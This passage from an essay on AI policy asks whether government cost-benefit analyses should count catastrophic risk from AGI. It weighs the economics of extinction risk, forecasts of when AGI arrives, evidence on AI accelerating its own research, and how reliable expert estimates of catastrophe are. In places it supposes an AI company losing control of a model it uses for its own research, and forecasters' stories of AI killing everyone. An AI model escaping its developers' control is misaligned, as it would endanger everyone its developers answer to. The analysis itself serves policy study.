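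Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, which gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that all the costs come at the start and the benefits only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate in official guidance, the benefits are still worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, and the total excludes benefits to people in other countries.

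The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points most needs support. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar and do not derive it, although the package would still break even at 0.062 points. Most of the money is for preventing pandemics. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and on the same assumptions that part would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 points, or one in 65,000.

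In Jones's main version, spending $400 billion over a decade would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their package. Both calculations imply that the lives of people alive today could alone justify large spending, but their estimates of what it would accomplish differ widely.

Both also assume that companies will develop advanced AI. If the decision is whether to build it at all, its benefits matter too. In slides from later the same year, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. Someone only mildly averse to risk should accept 33%. More cautious people should accept 2% or less, because they are already well off and would gain little from consuming more. But if AI also halved death rates, for example by curing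 cancer and heart disease, even quite cautious people should accept about 25%. This reasoning treats extinction only as the individual death of everyone alive. An analysis that leaves out AGI may therefore leave out enormous benefits as well as the catastrophe.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with how humanity's distant future goes, think extinction would be far worse than 8 billion deaths because it would also prevent all later lives. Nick Bostrom has estimated that there would be 10,000 trillion of those lives if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, each for a century. Counting those lives lowers the break-even probability in the example from one in 80,000 to one in 100 billion, and hardly any present harm could outweigh the risk of extinction.

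Shulman and Thornley object that a government that accepted this argument would have to make extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. It might, for example, cut Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. Because voters would not accept such sacrifices, Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. Giving the future a little weight has much less drastic effects. When Jones counts one future population the size of today's, optimal spending in the main version of the model rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

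In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the arithmetic behind Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. People today can perhaps make this century safer, but they have little influence over the ten million centuries after it.

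Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks unchanged, adds f × v. Even removing this century's risk completely would add the value of just one century, because the survivors would face the same danger in the next. Someone who believes that humanity is in great danger every century therefore has less reason to think that saving it now has astronomical value.

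The model is very simple, and Thorstad relaxes it in several ways. In one version, the value of each century grows with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2%, so high risk still weakens the longtermist's case.

These corrections can change a decision. Thorstad starts from a published estimate that a $250 billion programme against biological threats would save years of life for between $18 and $50 each. Including other dangers, with a total risk of 20% per century, raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme makes only the present century safer, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so some might still pay, but the best global health charities can save a year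 of life for about $100.

Longtermists could avoid the problem if this were an unusually dangerous period and the risk later fell permanently to a very low level. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, judges the arguments for this too weak unless they appeal to AI. A longtermist might say, for example, that a reliably controlled superintelligence could protect people from engineered viruses indefinitely. The case for giving the distant future so much weight may therefore depend on what we expect from AGI.

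Thorstad's objections are much weaker against the argument about people alive now. The gain from making this century safe is capped at the value of a century of human life, but that includes the lives of the 8 billion people already alive.

### Very small probabilities

A break-even probability of one in 100 billion also raises a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In it, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion trillion lives in return. You don't believe the stranger, but if you decide by multiplying probability by benefit, even a minute chance that the promise is true outweighs the money. If it doesn't, the stranger can promise more lives. Letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate every decision is called fanaticism.

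*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people should investigate even unlikely dangers if the harm would be great enough. It replies that this objection is not relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but that does not show they are right.

In the example, the charge of fanaticism has little force against a break-even probability of one in 80,000. Shulman and Thornley put US road deaths at about 41,000 a year, which gives an American roughly a one-in-800 chance of dying on the road over a decade. A 1% cut in that risk is a reduction of one in 80,000, and governments make road-safety rules for gains of about that size. The charge has more force against a probability of one in 100 billion, so it is much stronger against arguments that count all future people than against those that count only the living.

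Ord and colleagues answer a related objection, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They reply that without a plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, dropping it is no more dangerous than holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The same reply applies to the mugger, who might just as easily use the magic to kill people. But people have described plausible ways AGI could cause a catastrophe and ways it could prevent one, and these are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

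Another solution would be to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The economist Martin Weitzman argued against doing this in climate economics. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) considers disasters so far outside experience that we can learn little from data about how likely they are. In a normal bell curve with a known spread, extreme outcomes almost never happen. If people have to estimate the spread from limited data, they should use a curve with "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are still rare but much more likely. An extra unit of consumption also becomes ever more valuable as people approach ruin. Weitzman proved that, under certain conditions, this value rises faster than the probability of such outcomes falls as they get more extreme. The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption then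 grows without limit, a result called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman got a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much a society would pay to avoid its own destruction, but the answer depends heavily on that amount. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If the value of civilisation per person is 1,000 times current consumption, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to prevent it. If the value is 100 times current consumption, they should give up 33%. An economist who drops the worst outcomes is therefore making the most important choice in the analysis, usually without defending it. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of other possible catastrophes, though in 2009 he thought climate change was more worrying than any of them.

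Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which do not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. *Testing the dismal theorem* checked it against estimates from three widely used models of climate economics. Estimates from two of the models did not support it, and those from the third did so only at low discount rates.

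Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts criticisms of the theorem into three groups. Some economists point out that placing infinite value on the first unit saved for the future does not mean people should save everything. Others doubt that the tails are fat. Millner thinks extensions of the theorem can answer both. The third criticism, which Millner accepts, is that the theorem relies on a particular assumption about how bad it is for consumption to approach zero. With other reasonable assumptions, the result is finite, and the question becomes how much a society thinks it would lose in a catastrophe. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

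The argument about leaving out AGI does not depend on the dismal theorem, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be a finite loss. But Weitzman's criticism of arbitrary thresholds still applies. In the example, a probability threshold of one in 10,000 would exclude a catastrophe that accounts for almost 89% of the expected deaths.

### The largest risk and the most reducible one

Even if AGI carries most of the risk, a government should not necessarily spend most of its money there. Suppose the catastrophe in the example has a probability of 0.1%, which amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and the near-term harms account for 100,000. A programme that cut the near-term harms by 10% would save 10,000 lives. To save the same number in expectation, work on AGI would need to cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.125%, from 0.1% to 0.099875%.

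The excluded risk is 80 times as large as the near-term risk, so near-term work saves more lives per dollar only if each dollar removes a share of its risk more than 80 times as large as the share a dollar would remove from the excluded risk. Near-term work might meet that condition. Engineers can find the fault that makes a hospital's AI system miss tumours, correct it, and count how many more tumours doctors catch. Nobody could observe the probability of extinction falling from 0.1% to 0.099875%, and it might even rise if a well-meant rule drove the riskiest research to a country with fewer safeguards.

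In the main version of Jones's model, the best amount of spending falls to zero if the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%. Yet a 0.1% risk accounts for 99% of the expected deaths in the example. The best amount is also zero at a 1% risk if spending is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes. So a risk can be by far the largest and still not be worth spending money on if the money would achieve too little.

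The first measures a government takes may be much more effective than that. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and they expected the earliest spending to do the most good. One reason is that measures overlap. Suppose a pandemic can cause an existential catastrophe only if an engineered virus first infects 1,000 people and then spreads out of control, and each step has a 10% chance. The overall risk is then 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance reduce the risk to 0.5%. An early-warning system that halves the second chance would remove half a percentage point on its own, but only a quarter of a point once the laboratories are safer.

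If no measure available now could change the odds of an AGI catastrophe, a government would lose little by leaving it out of a spending plan, however large AGI's share of the risk. But officials can't know whether any measure would help without examining the options, and an analysis that excludes AGI doesn't prompt them to do that.

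## Could AGI arrive within the period that policy plans for?

An analyst who leaves AGI out because it is remote is relying on a forecast, and forecasts go out of date. *Are AI existential risks real*, published in July 2025 by the Washington think tank Brookings, is a useful test case because it gives its reasons in enough detail to check. It calls developing AGI "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on misalignment, but advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, largely because AGI seems "remote" and there is "still plenty of time". Most of its argument for waiting therefore depends on that forecast being right.

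### A forecast from July 2025

One of the claims behind Brookings's forecast was that scaling had "hit a wall", with more training data and computing power bringing diminishing returns. OpenAI's records are now evidence against this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the ability of the company's models to predict text has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

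Brookings also saw no sign that the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023 was continuing. It cited GPT-4.5, a modest advance that made up answers about 37% of the time. But METR had reported four months earlier that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been growing exponentially since 2019. That growth has since sped up.

The boldest claim was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help,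 but still failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. These results are evidence that agents are getting close to a technician's level, although a technician with the same record would need close supervision.

Brookings was more accurate about where AI was progressing. It observed that letting models compute for longer before answering had helped mainly in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress has been slower on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The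 models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This limit is less reassuring than it was in 2025. AI research involves a lot of programming and mathematics, and AI has made a lot of progress in both. *Live Science* reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September 2026 about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

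Finally, Brookings cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the professional body that told the White House in 2016 that most of the field was sceptical about superintelligence. In the AAAI's March 2025 report, 76% of 475 researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about whether this method would work, not when AGI would arrive, so a researcher who expected a new technique to produce AGI by 2029 could truthfully have answered "very unlikely".

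Companies have not relied on scaling alone, either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. Their overall capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The AAAI report also lists weaknesses that better coding would not obviously fix, such as difficulty learning continually and dealing with the physical world. The survey therefore gives reason to doubt that today's methods will be enough to reach AGI, but it does not show that AGI is far off.

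Brookings' main reasons for calling AGI remote have mostly failed, but its conclusion could still be correct.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

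In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's definition of AGI includes complicated projects that take months. The table below extends the November figure at three rates to show when the horizon would reach that length, counting three months of work as 500 hours and a year as 2,000. The middle rate is close to the average from 2019 to 2025.

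| Doubling time | Horizon reaches three months of work | Horizon reaches a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Early 2028 | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| 12 months | Early 2031 | Early 2033 |

Even if progress slowed to less than a third of its current rate, the horizon would reach three months of work in a little over four years. But an AI with that horizon would not necessarily be AGI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The people METR times, like new hires, don't know the project and so take longer than an experienced colleague would. The tasks have clear instructions and mostly don't involve other people. Agents also performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic checks.

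Long horizons are also hard to measure. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November estimate of 27 hours was close to the original prediction, although METR had by then switched to harder tasks.

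A longer task is not always proportionately harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending AI time horizons from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked. This matters less for extrapolating from today's horizons, because above 30 minutes difficulty rose by a fairly steady amount each time task length doubled.

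The most serious objection comes from data on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark estimates of AI's horizon (the length of task it completes 80% of the time) with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

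That is compatible with agents finishing almost half of tasks that take two to four hours, because the same agents can still fail one in five much shorter tasks. Some of those failures may be unavoidable. Naam discusses the objection that real work includes impossible tasks, which would lower an 80% horizon in particular. But unreliability matters a great deal for AGI, because a firm can't hand over a lawsuit to a system that fails one in five short tasks unless the system can also detect and correct its mistakes.

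If the horizon for real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put it only 18 months behind. Naam argues that the real-work horizon is growing much more slowly and that the gap is widening. Naam's evidence for this covers only June to October 2026, too short a period to establish a long-term trend. But if Naam is right, the dates in the table are a poor guide to when AI could do most jobs.

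### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Extrapolation could also give dates that are too late. If AI does more of the work of improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, each generation could take less time to develop than the last. Two sets of company data from November 2026 are relevant to whether this process has begun.

The first is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

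This shows that the first stage of training has improved quickly at one company, but not why. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on help from AI: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic, points out that the measure also omits everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning. Nobody knows what level of loss would correspond to AGI.

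The second comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusually wide access to its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

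The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had a single jump in the speed of their progress rather than a self-reinforcing acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. The speed of Anthropic's progress doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same improvement arriving later.

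In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's results strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Computing power could be a bottleneck, because researchers need it to run experiments and more AI labour does not supply it. Davidson thinks the doubling already achieved rules out the strictest version of this bottleneck, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

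### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its dates several times this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The biggest reason for this change was METR's work on Anthropic, so anyone persuaded by nostalgebraist has reason to give it less weight.

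The group's forecasts have erred in both directions. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. More recently, the group underestimated progress. In August 2026, the AI-driven acceleration that the group now infers from METR's estimates had less than a 4% chance even in its most aggressive model.

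Other prominent forecasts appeared in the last quarter of 2026. *The Free Press Journal* reported a forecast by Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in October, and *Digg* reported one by his co-founder Shane Legg in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had said earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he said he had changed his mind. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date in a debate that Patel published, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

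| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
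| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The milestones differ, so part of the spread does not reflect disagreement. An AI could do what most people can do and still be far from matching the best expert in every field. Full automation is more demanding still. These five people are also not a representative sample, because they all have strong public views and two of them help run a company that is trying to build AGI.

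Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. But the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, which a system could answer without being able to run an office.

Even Erdil, who is known for expecting a longer wait and gave the most cautious forecast in the table, put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, with a median of 2040. For a plan that runs to the end of 2028, that is twice the 10% chance of AGI within the planning horizon that the earlier worked example assumed.

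### Arrival and effects

Policymakers mostly care about how AI affects people, and those effects could come long after the technology itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish three stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change their habits to use them. They argue that the later stages would still take decades even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

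Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. When hospitals did adopt a more complex tool to predict sepsis, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

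They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the speed of adoption will depend on the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious. Hospitals may have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without any decision by the hospital. Adopting a chatbot also doesn't require building a new factory. The group also rejects the idea that learning from the real world has to be slow. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in months, so a future AI that learned as efficiently as a person might not need decades.

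The figure for doctors counts those who use AI without measuring how much they depend on it, so it is open to the same criticism as the 40%. The group's better argument is that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled users, face little regulation and start using new models immediately. If one lost control of a model it used for its own research, the danger would be the same however slowly hospitals adopted AI.

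Narayanan and Kapoor disagree because they think that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. That distinction is hard to maintain when a company first deploys AI on a large scale inside its own laboratory. Their argument is much stronger on jobs and growth, which depend on millions of employers. It would support a budget office that expected only modest effects in the first few years after AGI.

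Economic forecasts are consistent with slow diffusion of AI but don't establish it. In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of economists and other groups in which the median forecast was 2.5% growth, which would not be unusual for the United States. Someone who thought AGI unlikely could give that answer, and so could someone who expected AGI soon but thought firms would take decades to use it well. These two people would want very different things from a national security analysis.

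### Two, five and fifteen years

The evidence does not settle whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2028. Credible forecasts range from about a one-in-five chance to better than even. An analysis covering that period could reasonably treat "no AGI" as the central case for jobs, schools or tax revenue, where slow adoption would limit the effects even if AGI did arrive. The same assumption is much riskier in an analysis of national security or the AI companies, because the effects there could begin before anyone released a product.

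Analysts can no longer safely assume that AGI will not arrive within five years. Legg, Hassabis and Patel all give dates before the end of 2031. To rule AGI out over that period, an analyst would need to show that progress on checkable tasks will not carry over to messy ones, or that some bottleneck will stop progress. Naam's data give some support to the first claim, and a shortage of computing power might be such a bottleneck, but neither justifies near-certainty that AGI will not arrive by then.

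Leaving AGI out of a fifteen-year analysis needs even more justification. Even Erdil's median date falls within that period, and Brookings' preferred expert, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". AGI would still belong in the analysis if it spread slowly. If it arrived in 2032 and took 40 years to spread, the first nine years would fall before the end of 2041. The Congressional Budget Office's only figure for AI covers the decade when AGI would have had the least time to change the economy.

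## Are estimates of AGI catastrophe reliable enough to guide policy?

The expected loss from AGI depends on the probability that AGI arrives within the period and the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. People who forecast its arrival can check their reasoning against new test results every few months. The probability of catastrophe is much harder to check because nothing like it has ever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any existing estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Part of their reasoning is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts.

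### Where a probability could come from

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer uses the records of similar drivers in the same city to estimate how likely a driver is to crash. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI doesn't have one. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these is much evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

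Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an event's uniqueness is a matter of degree. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also be classed with failed negotiations or with countries leaving international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human extinction caused by AI is much less like anything on record.

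A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though none ever has. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of recorded small ones, and use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy world agriculture. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an estimate of how much computing power AGI would need, based on a comparison with the human brain. Even if that estimate were correct, it would not show whether people would lose control of AGI.

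Estimates of AGI catastrophe therefore rest on personal judgement. Forecasters who have explained their estimates in writing mostly offer stories. In one, AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better. In another, AI goes into space for resources and leaves people alone. Even a forecaster with a proper model would have to account for the chance that the model was wrong, as Ord and colleagues' formula requires, and no model can provide that probability.

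All of this applies equally to reassuring estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has no better data than someone who puts it at 10%.

### Risks that might be zero

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that further research might tell us.

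Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is an asteroid called YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected only how imprecisely they had measured its orbit. Further observations soon brought the figure close to zero. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is uncertain in a different way. The weapons exist, and whether leaders use them depends on quarrels and mistakes that haven't happened yet, so more research is unlikely to show that there was never any danger. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't count nuclear war as a speculative risk.

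Like the asteroid, AI may turn out never to have been a danger, if the ordinary ways of training advanced systems never produce one that turns against people. But 2% was the best estimate anyone had while the asteroid's orbit was uncertain, and it was a good reason to keep watching. Watching an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous, whereas the most informative test of a superintelligence would require building one. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects the basic disagreements about AI safety to remain open until it is too late to change course. If that is right, waiting for better measurements, as astronomers can with asteroids, would not work for AI.

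### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best attempt to forecast these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants worked in four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good reasons. Because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers scored the long-range questions by how well participants predicted one another's forecasts.

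The median AI expert gave a 3% probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Their lower quartile was too close to zero to see on the published graph, so the experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times as high.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence to confirm what they already think when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. In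 a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different example probabilities. Trained forecasters are probably harder to sway, but the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have drawn the experts towards that figure.

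### How the forecasts have turned out

By the second half of 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
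| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone determined to use the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. They reason that trained generalists have usually forecast more accurately than specialists.

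This doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk.

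But the superforecasters' figure was low partly because they expected AGI to come late, if at all. In a separate survey, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% when the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. For a reader who now expects AGI sooner than the superforecasters did in 2022, the higher figure is the better guide to the superforecasters' views.

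The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its respondents have also tended to expect slower progress than occurred. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than a year later. One early success doesn't make 60% a bad forecast, but there are other cases. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours long by the end of 2026. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

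Other forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for that year were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a disaster in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Panellists gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

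| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also forecast disasters of this size from any cause. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI if progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. These experts therefore judged that AI accounts for most of the catastrophic risk only if progress is rapid, which is the scenario near-term analyses usually leave out. Their forecasts are still personal judgements, with no better reference class than the tournament had.

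### What a track record can show

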